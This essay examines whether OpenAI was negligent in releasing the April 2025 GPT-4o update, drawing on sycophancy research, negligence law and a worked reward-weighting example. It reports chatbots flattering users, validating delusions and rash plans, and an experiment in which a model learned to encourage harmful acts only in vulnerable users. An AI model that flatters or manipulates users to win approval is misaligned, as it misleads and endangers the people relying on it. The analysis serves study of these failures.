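# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a test of developer negligence

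## Sycophancy, model updates and the meaning of negligence

On 24 and 25 April 2025 the American company OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the longer post, OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model "slightly off" before launch, and that it had launched anyway because users in a trial liked the update. It described this decision as "the wrong call". The episode raises the questions of whether OpenAI was negligent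 or merely unlucky in releasing the update, and how far the quick withdrawal counts in its favour.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. The word is much older than chatbots and implies a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Greek *sukophantēs*, from the words for "fig" and "show", and points out that calculated insincerity for personal gain requires someone who wants something. Researchers on language models have mostly dropped this implication. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs because experimenters can seldom observe intent.

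Researchers have studied agreement with false claims more than any other form of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that would otherwise answer 6 but now answers 5 is showing sycophantic agreement. If it also tells the user they are fantastic, that is sycophantic praise, which it could have given while correcting the arithmetic.

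Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, note that congratulating a child on 5 + 5 may be appropriate, while the same words to a mathematics professor would be flattery. They score the quality of the user's contribution (V) and the ability one would expect of that user (E), and let the warranted praise (W) rise with the gap V − E. The sycophancy score is max(0, P − W), the amount by which the actual praise (P) exceeds the warranted praise. By this measure GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of 2026, praised too much in 15.1% of its responses overall and in 53.9% of its responses to moral reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions and 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning. Excessive praise is more common where there is no answer key, which is also where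 a developer will find it hardest to test for.

Validation is the form of sycophancy that turned the April update from an annoyance into a safety problem. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling without judging anyone's work, and it is usually harmless and often kind. Validation becomes harmful when the model validates a delusion or a rash plan. OpenAI (2025) included examples in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. In one, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and the wrong reply is that this makes perfect sense. In another, a user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow. The wrong reply celebrates the user's energy and lists cheap flights, which would validate a rash plan even if every flight were real.

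An answer can be sycophantic without containing a factual error, and warm without being sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the model shifts toward it; and the shift makes the answer a less reliable guide to the truth, for instance because the model omits a needed correction or leaves a doubtful premise unchallenged. Sympathy for a bereaved user fails the third condition, so it isn't sycophantic. They have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is closer to a proposal than a working tool.

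Sycophancy is loosely defined, which matters for judging a developer. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely over which behaviours qualify. Test results also vary with the behaviour measured. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. A company can truthfully report that it tested for sycophancy and still ship a sycophantic model, so judging the company requires knowing which form it tested for.

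### Dishonesty without a liar

Accusing software of dishonesty may seem odd, because a liar means to deceive and nobody has shown that GPT-4o meant anything. Some researchers avoid the question of intent by defining deception by its effects. An early survey, *AI Deception* (2023), classed sycophancy as a kind of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour that does not require intent: deception is a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Ye and colleagues object that classing sycophancy as deception makes the label depend on what users come to believe, which most studies of sycophancy do not measure.

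A narrower argument avoids that dispute. A model's praise for a business plan is presented as an assessment of the plan, and the user takes it as one. If the model would have praised a bad plan just as warmly, the praise carries no information about the plan's quality. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misleads a driver in the same way, and the driver's complaint against whoever fitted it doesn't depend on the gauge having mental states. OpenAI also used the language of honesty in its first post, calling the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and promising more guardrails for honesty.

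Users are badly placed to correct for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. If users like the defect, the developer is responsible for catching it.

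### How OpenAI updates a chatbot

OpenAI often updates ChatGPT's models without renaming them. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the base model to imitate example answers, some written by people and some by other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer.

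The weight on each reward signal affects which answers training favors. In a hypothetical case, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.74. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. Raising the weight on approval can therefore make training favor flattery even if nobody asks for it. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

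OpenAI tries out many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality among other things. They can reveal only the faults that somebody wrote prompts and scoring for.
- In hands-on checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", its own experts talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves.
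- Safety evaluations are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. In April 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test a small number of real users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one.

An A/B test measures whether people like the new model. Given what Cheng and colleagues found, a sycophantic model could pass it easily.

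After releasing a model, OpenAI can intervene in two ways. It can quickly edit the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, or it can replace the model itself. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the April update was a new set of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Changing the instructions could therefore reduce the problem, but only a rollback could remove it.

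### Negligence in morals and in law

To be negligent is to fail to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take against a foreseeable risk to others. The idea is moral before it is legal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* compares the basic norm, that people should take appropriate care around the bodies and property of others, with the warnings that adults give children at playgrounds. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Someone who sues for the tort of negligence has to establish four elements, each as more probable than not:

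1. Duty: the defendant owed the injured person an obligation to be careful.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Causation: the carelessness produced the injury. It is not enough that a careless defendant and an injured plaintiff crossed paths.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a harm of a kind that the law protects against.

Moral negligence doesn't require an injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has been negligent in the ordinary sense, though no one can sue. Similarly, OpenAI could have been careless in releasing the April update even if no user ever proves an injury. A plaintiff could also prove an injury and still lose by failing to show that OpenAI breached its duty of care. Under the fourth element, injury, courts allow claims for bodily harm and, within limits, psychiatric harm, but they generally refuse claims for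 purely financial loss caused by carelessness. A user who was harmed after the model persuaded them to stop taking medication would therefore have a stronger claim than one who lost money on a business the model encouraged.

The standard of care is objective. In the leading English case, a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to reduce the danger and made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1881 that a jury asks whether it thinks the defendant acted prudently, and that the defendant's own opinion does not decide the matter. Good intentions would therefore not protect OpenAI from a finding of negligence. A court would compare OpenAI with a reasonable developer that has the same expertise and information, which is a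 high bar for one of the world's leading AI companies.

How much care is reasonable? American lawyers often start from a formula by the judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York harbour. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller, took on water and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak, although two tugs with pumps were close by. Hand had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, and he reasoned that the duty to take a precaution depends on three quantities. An omission is negligent when

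B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the gravity of the resulting loss. A precaution that costs $10,000 and removes a 2% chance of a $1 million loss prevents an expected loss of $20,000, and leaving it out is negligent. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $5,000 and leaving it out is reasonable. For a chatbot, B includes the cost of further tests and whatever users lose while they wait for an improvement. P and L have to cover everyone who will use the model, so a harm that is very rare per conversation can still weigh heavily.

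Hand offered the algebra tentatively and applied it with restraint. He remarked that a barge must not be its attendant's prison, and he held only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours in daylight. He reviewed an 1843 decision against an unattended schooner that drifted into another ship, even though leaving ships empty was the custom of that harbour. But he left open whether custom might excuse an attendant's absence at night. The fact that no other company held back a launch because of flattery would therefore be relevant to a developer's case, but it may not be a sufficient defence.

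Theorists disagree about the purpose of such a calculation, and the disagreement affects this case. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, holds that liability exists to give people the right incentive to invest in safety. On that view, a court should weigh the benefits to millions of contented users against injuries to a few. Ernest Weinrib, who defends the rival theory of corrective justice, replies that the plaintiff is complaining of a personal wrong, so the court must ask whether the defendant was careful enough toward that person. Weinrib's approach could still favor developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with a rule that denies recovery to people who were harmed because they were unusually sensitive, and OpenAI might say this of a user in a manic episode. That argument seems weak even for products with a handful of customers, and weaker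 for one with 500 million users. Some of those users are in such a state on any given day, and OpenAI knows this because it already tests answers about suicide.

Negligence is also less serious than intention or recklessness. A person acts intentionally if they aim at the harm or know that it is practically certain to follow, and recklessly if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. A person is negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, or notice it and do too little. OpenAI wanted users to like the update, which is very different from wanting to hurt them. Recklessness would require evidence that the people who approved the launch knew the model might, for example, encourage delusions, and chose to accept that risk. A tester's remark that something felt slightly off is not enough to show this, though it might be the kind of remark that a careful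 company would have followed up.

### Two decisions, three verdicts

People who have judged the episode tend toward one of three verdicts: OpenAI was negligent; it made a reasonable error, taking adequate care on the information it had although the decision turned out badly; or it behaved well, because it withdrew the update within days and explained itself in public. Only the first two exclude each other, and both concern the decision to release the model on 24 April. The third concerns what OpenAI did after it discovered the problem, so it is compatible with either of the others. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message, then stops and calls an ambulance, has driven carelessly and acted well afterwards. Whether OpenAI responded well or badly does not change whether it took adequate care when it released the model.

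Hand's barge case divides responsibility in the same way. The barges broke away because men from the tug had tied them up badly, and Hand did not blame the *Anna C*'s owner for that or for the collision. But he held the owner partly responsible for the sinking, because an attendant on board would have found the leak and called for help. The two faults in the harbour belonged to different parties. OpenAI made both decisions about ChatGPT, so it is tempting to judge them as one.

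The date on which OpenAI discovered the problem is open to argument. OpenAI reported that it spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. A developer's obligation begins before it is certain there is a problem, and grows as reports come in.

### Judging April 2025 with the knowledge of April 2025

People who know an outcome tend to see it as more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias threatens any judgment about the release. OpenAI wrote in its longer post that, looking back, the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important", but by then it knew the outcome. Expert testers probably voice some unease before many launches, and people forget it when nothing goes wrong. A fair judgment depends on how the testers' impressions should have looked at the time, alongside good evaluation scores and a favourable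 A/B test.

The evidence that bears on the release is therefore what OpenAI knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, by 24 April. It includes the research on sycophancy published by then, the test results, the testers' remarks, and the internal discussions of the risk, which by OpenAI's own account had gone on "for a while". It also includes the company's stated standards. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI wrote that its models should give critical feedback when appropriate, and that it had begun to collect prompts for testing how well models followed each principle in the document. The screenshots that users posted after the launch, the Iceland example of October 2025 and the experiments of 2026 are excluded because they came later. The facts OpenAI disclosed when it admitted making the "wrong call" count as evidence, but its later opinion of the decision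 counts for little.

The relevant record of OpenAI's conduct after discovery covers when the first complaints reached the company, how fast it acted, what it told users and whether it checked that its corrections worked. Much of this is not public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), whose contributors include former technologists from American regulators, listed what outsiders still did not know three months later. They did not know who had approved the update or what score it had to reach before release. They also did not know what testing had verified the fixes afterwards, or how OpenAI had told users that the model had been validating their doubts and fuelling their anger.

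After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars American federal courts from treating a later safeguard as proof that it should have existed already, partly so that companies need not fear making repairs. Courts may admit a later safeguard for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. Later research also has limited use as evidence. An experiment from 2026 cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in April 2025, but it can help establish whether flattery from a chatbot causes harm, because causation does not depend on what anyone knew at the time.

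## What was known about flattering chatbots before April 2025

By 24 April 2025, researchers had been warning for more than three years that a model trained to win approval could learn to flatter. Some OpenAI staff had worried since 2020 about emotionally vulnerable people who confided in chatbots. People rarely connected the two concerns, and the argument over negligence depends largely on whether a careful developer would have done so before releasing the April update.

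### Public research, 2021 to 2024

The warning began as a thought experiment in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in September 2021. Cotra compared the people who train AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in the interview, so may hire a "Sycophant", who keeps the child happy in the short term regardless of the long-term consequences. Training on human approval carries the same risk, because people sometimes approve of an answer that only looks good. In one of Cotra's examples, a model that gives financial advice learns to put customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns please them. Cotra was writing about far more powerful systems than the chatbots of 2025, and offered no evidence that any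 existing model flattered its users.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, with demonstrating sycophancy in 2022. Perez's team used multiple-choice questions in which an imaginary user first describes their views, for instance on politics or philosophy. Models trained on human feedback tended to choose the answer that matched those views.

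*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested whether models would agree with incorrect sums. When asked about these sums, all but the smallest model correctly disagreed almost every time. When the prompt added that the user believed the sum, the models tended to switch to the user's answer. A developer needs only two versions of each question to run this test, and the method was public by August 2023, but it does not measure praise or validation.

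Sharma and colleagues also examined whether human ratings were part of the cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers. But even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once training optimises for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later gave a mathematical account of this effect, in which training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the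 high-scoring ones.

OpenAI had particular reason to notice the 2023 results because two of the five assistants Sharma and colleagues tested were its own GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Companies usually pay annotators to rate answers, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users, who may be asking about their own marriage or drinking and may reward an answer for telling them what they hoped to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this case five months before the April update. They trained a small open model on such ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from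 cues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues assumed the 2% figure for their experiment, and it is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable in this way. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, though, would have been half a million people. The experiment differed from the April update in ways that favour OpenAI. It had no real users, and it trained on user approval until approval stopped rising, whereas OpenAI added thumbs data to several other reward signals. A developer could learn from the paper what kind of failure to look for, but not how likely it was in a model trained as GPT-4o was.

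Williams and colleagues also ran their manipulative models through the public sycophancy tests from the 2023 study, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. OpenAI could argue that the standard tests might not have caught the problem. A critic could reply that Williams and colleagues had specifically warned developers against trusting averages across all users, and had recommended inspecting suspicious conversations and building dedicated tests.

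Research published after April 2025 has complicated the idea that human ratings teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt before any training on human preferences. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model after post-training. These findings suggest that a developer who doubted the simple version of the theory would have been partly right, but they would not have justified treating users' approval as safe to train on.

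### What OpenAI had seen for itself

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal discussions comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

One reported dispute at OpenAI over the risks of chatbots predates ChatGPT. In 2020 the company sold access to its language model to outside developers, including Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed the chatbots to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders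 and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and others argued that letting Replika use the technology was risky, while colleagues answered that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

Krueger later told the reporters that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." This is the most damaging sentence in the public record about OpenAI's foresight. Krueger gave the interview after the harm had become public, so hindsight could easily have sharpened the memory. But the memos, the tests and the argument date from 2020 and 2021, so the concern itself did not come from hindsight. Krueger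 foresaw harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot built to hold people's attention. Flattery is one way to hold attention, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone in the Replika dispute predicted a general-purpose assistant would start endorsing its users' delusions.

In 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. This prompted a new discussion inside OpenAI about how misaligned models might manipulate people. In May 2024, the company introduced a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than before, and when the testing ended they told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI then decided to study, for the first time, how its product affected users' emotions.

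*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part study that safety researchers at OpenAI carried out with the MIT Media Lab in late 2024. To study ordinary use, the researchers collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. No person read the text of the conversations. The researchers also ran a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with some assigned to text and others to a neutral or a more engaging voice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

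*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. These are correlations, because the researchers assigned people to voices and topics but let them decide how long to talk. People who already had less social contact tended to use the chatbot somewhat more, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice reported less dependence than people with text, so the trial did not show that a warmer manner does harm. An OpenAI manager who read these results in March 2025 could reasonably have concluded that heavy users needed attention, without concluding that an agreeable personality was dangerous.

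Two passages in Phang and colleagues' paper are harder for OpenAI to explain away. The introduction cites Williams and colleagues for emerging evidence that an AI may exploit social cues, for example through sycophancy, to raise its preference ratings. So at least some OpenAI employees knew of the research on user feedback and thought it relevant to ChatGPT. The paper later observes that emotionally charged use is concentrated in a small group, and that any effects on these users "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform". That warning applies to the kind of evidence an A/B test provides, and it came from inside OpenAI shortly before the company relied on such a test.

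Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The safety researchers had thought of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea lapsed for months. Scepticism about a correlational study with many dropouts is defensible, but a break reminder is such a small measure that even weak evidence might have justified it. A reminder would not have made the April update less sycophantic, so the lapse is more useful as evidence of how the company handled such warnings than as an explanation of what followed.

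### The rule against flattery

The edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 11 April, two weeks before the update, instructed the assistant to help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It said that factual answers should not change with the way a user phrases a question, and that an assistant asked for a critique should act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". A neighbouring section ruled out white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the wrong reply assures him that she will if he is truly sorry.

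This rule makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that flattery was an unfamiliar problem. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that members of OpenAI's model-behaviour team told The Verge in February that eliminating sycophancy was a priority. The same month, OpenAI published its Model Spec test prompts. The company therefore had a written standard and a way to test compliance with it, but it had not added a sycophancy test to its release process.

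In April 2025, OpenAI treated flattery in the document as a fault in honesty and quality, not as a health hazard. The stated objection to sycophancy was that it "erodes trust". The examples under the rule concerned a definition of the electoral college, a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and a question about which president the assistant prefers. None involved a paranoid or manic user; OpenAI wrote the examples about newscasters and the flight to Iceland later. OpenAI also gave the rule "user" authority, which meant that a user's explicit instructions could override it, and reserved platform-level authority for limits that nobody may change.

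### The signs of spring 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and was teaching them cosmic secrets. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his lieutenants to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the matter "on our radar" as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

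Kwon's remark helps OpenAI because, if the behaviour was new in March, the company had not foreseen it in 2021 or 2024, whatever individual employees had feared. But the remark also hurts OpenAI by dating its first notice to the month before the update. From then on, the company no longer had to rely on academic papers to predict that ChatGPT might feed a user's grandiose beliefs, because people were sending its chief executive what looked like examples.

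OpenAI had some means of following up. Its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search for self-harm or psychological distress. Phang and colleagues had just shown that automated classifiers could scan millions of conversations for emotional dependence while protecting users' privacy. Their categories did not include delusion, so someone would have had to write and check one for it. That would have taken some work, but much less than training and releasing a new version of GPT-4o.

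Ordinary users were complaining too. The Ars Technica article appeared on 21 April, three days before the rollout began, and concerned the version of GPT-4o already in use. The technology site eWeek described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people said the chatbot was relentlessly chipper and would not push back on even their worst ideas. Most of these complaints expressed irritation, which is a poor guide to danger, but they did show that the existing model already tended to flatter. A developer that adds a reward for pleasing users to such a model has less room for error than one whose model is too blunt.

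### How much OpenAI could have foreseen

By 24 April, OpenAI could have known that user ratings can reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues had found this tendency in ratings by people, Williams and colleagues had produced an extreme form of it with simulated thumbs data, and OpenAI's own researchers had cited the second result. Hindsight makes warnings easier to pick out, and no company can test for every hazard someone has imagined. Cotra's essay alone describes several other ways AI could go wrong. But OpenAI had already singled out sycophancy, forbidding it in its own rules and calling it a priority two months earlier.

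Whether OpenAI could have foreseen that this update would validate delusions on a large scale is harder to decide. The argument that it could depends on combining several pieces of evidence. Williams and colleagues had shown a model singling out vulnerable users for harmful encouragement. The Replika dispute had shown that such users exist and confide in chatbots, and according to the study with MIT, averages would hide them. The emails suggested that ChatGPT was already drawing some people into strange beliefs. Anyone who considered all of this together would have worried about a new reward for user approval.

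The opposing argument is that probably nobody considered all this evidence together, and that each piece could be read as no cause for alarm. The manipulative model was a small one in a simulation. Replika was a companion app, while ChatGPT was a tool for work and homework. The study had found a problem with heavy use but none with a warm personality, and the emails might have come from a handful of unusual people. OpenAI wrote in its longer post that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much "even a year ago", and that this use had not been a primary focus at the time. That explanation is somewhat plausible for early 2024 but much less so for April 2025, since by November 2024 the company was already asking users whether they considered ChatGPT a friend.

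Whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. Many people in April 2025 could have predicted that a chatbot which tells people what they want to hear would eventually tell it to someone who was ill, though few could have predicted that it would congratulate someone on hearing radio signals through the walls. The broader description seems the right one for choosing precautions, because a developer can take the same precautions without knowing which delusion its model will endorse. It can test the model for sycophancy, include users in distress among the test cases, and delay the release if the results are bad.

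The narrower description matters more for judging how serious the fault was. In Hand's formula, the research on ratings bears mainly on P, the probability that the update would flatter, and OpenAI had good reason to think P was substantial. Its knowledge of L, the gravity of the loss, was less complete. A company that thinks flattery is merely annoying will greatly underestimate L and spend too little on prevention, which is ordinary negligence if it had the means to know better. A finding of recklessness would require that the people who approved the launch knew of the danger to vulnerable users, and nothing public shows that they did. The most important missing fact is what Altman's lieutenants found between receiving the emails in March and the launch on 24 April. If they read the conversations and recognised delusions, OpenAI knew far more about L than its rules and tests suggest. If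 they had not yet looked, the company released a more agreeable model before answering its chief executive's question about the current one.

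## How the April update was trained to please users

The April update combined several improvements that OpenAI had developed in parallel, including fresher training data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, then kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Nobody intended to make the model sycophantic, so the question for negligence is whether OpenAI should have expected the combined changes to have that effect.

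### OpenAI's account

OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding thumbs data as a reward signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because users prefer agreeable answers.

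In its first post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels about one answer when they read it. A user whose business plan is praised will rate that answer long before they know whether the business will succeed.

The two posts are not fully consistent about thumbs ratings. The first says OpenAI routinely uses them to teach its models, while the second calls them an "additional" signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose example answers, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

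Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on Monday 28 April, teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This simpler diagnosis is compatible with OpenAI's published account, but it attributes the problem mostly to one ingredient instead of a combination. The difference matters because a company has a better excuse for missing an unexpected combination than for giving one ingredient too much weight.

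OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and hedged most of it with "may have", "we believe" and "likely". Neither post reports how OpenAI weighted the reward signals, how much sycophancy increased or how much each change contributed. OpenAI also did not say what its primary signal measured, how many ratings it used or which users supplied them. Without these details, outsiders can judge whether the mechanism is plausible but cannot confirm that it caused the April update's behaviour.

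### A worked example

A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can produce a flatterer together. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model can write two replies. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs data. The flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on thumbs data. If thumbs data has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

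- honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply leads by 0.2 − 0.6w. Its lead disappears at w = 1/3, and above that weight training favours flattery.

| Weight on thumbs data (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Lead of the honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
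| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

Suppose two teams each propose adding 0.2 to the weight on thumbs data. Each team tests its change against the existing model, finds that the honest reply still wins, and reports no problem. When the company adopts both changes, w rises to 0.4 and the flattering reply wins. Both teams reported their results correctly, but neither tested the combined model that the company released.

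A change can have the same effect without altering the weights. Fresher data or memory, for example, might bring in conversations where the primary signal distinguishes honesty from flattery less reliably. Suppose such a change cuts the honest reply's advantage on the primary signal from 0.2 to 0.05. The honest reply would still lead by 0.05 if thumbs data had no weight, but it would trail by 0.04 with w = 0.2. OpenAI may have meant something like this when it said the changes had weakened the primary signal "in aggregate", though it gave no such detail.

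In this example, the honest reply wins at both w = 0 and w = 0.2, so a team that recorded only the winner in separate tests would see no difference. If the team also recorded the margin, it would see the honest reply's lead fall by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.08, and could calculate that a second change of the same size would reverse the ranking.

In practice, training makes high-scoring replies more likely instead of always choosing the winner. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses a standard idealised formula for this, in which the trained model's probability of writing a reply is proportional to

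(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 10. With no weight on thumbs data, the trained model flatters 12% of the time. With w = 0.2 it flatters 31% of the time, and with w = 0.4 it flatters 60% of the time. On these numbers, each change that passed as harmless would have more than doubled the rate of flattery, and a team would have seen the increase if it had measured flattery at all.

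### Experiments on training with users' approval

The closest public parallel to the April update comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

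The weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and lowered the average helpfulness score in offline tests by 4%. The weight of 0.3 raised the rate by 28% and lowered the score by 16%. The models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

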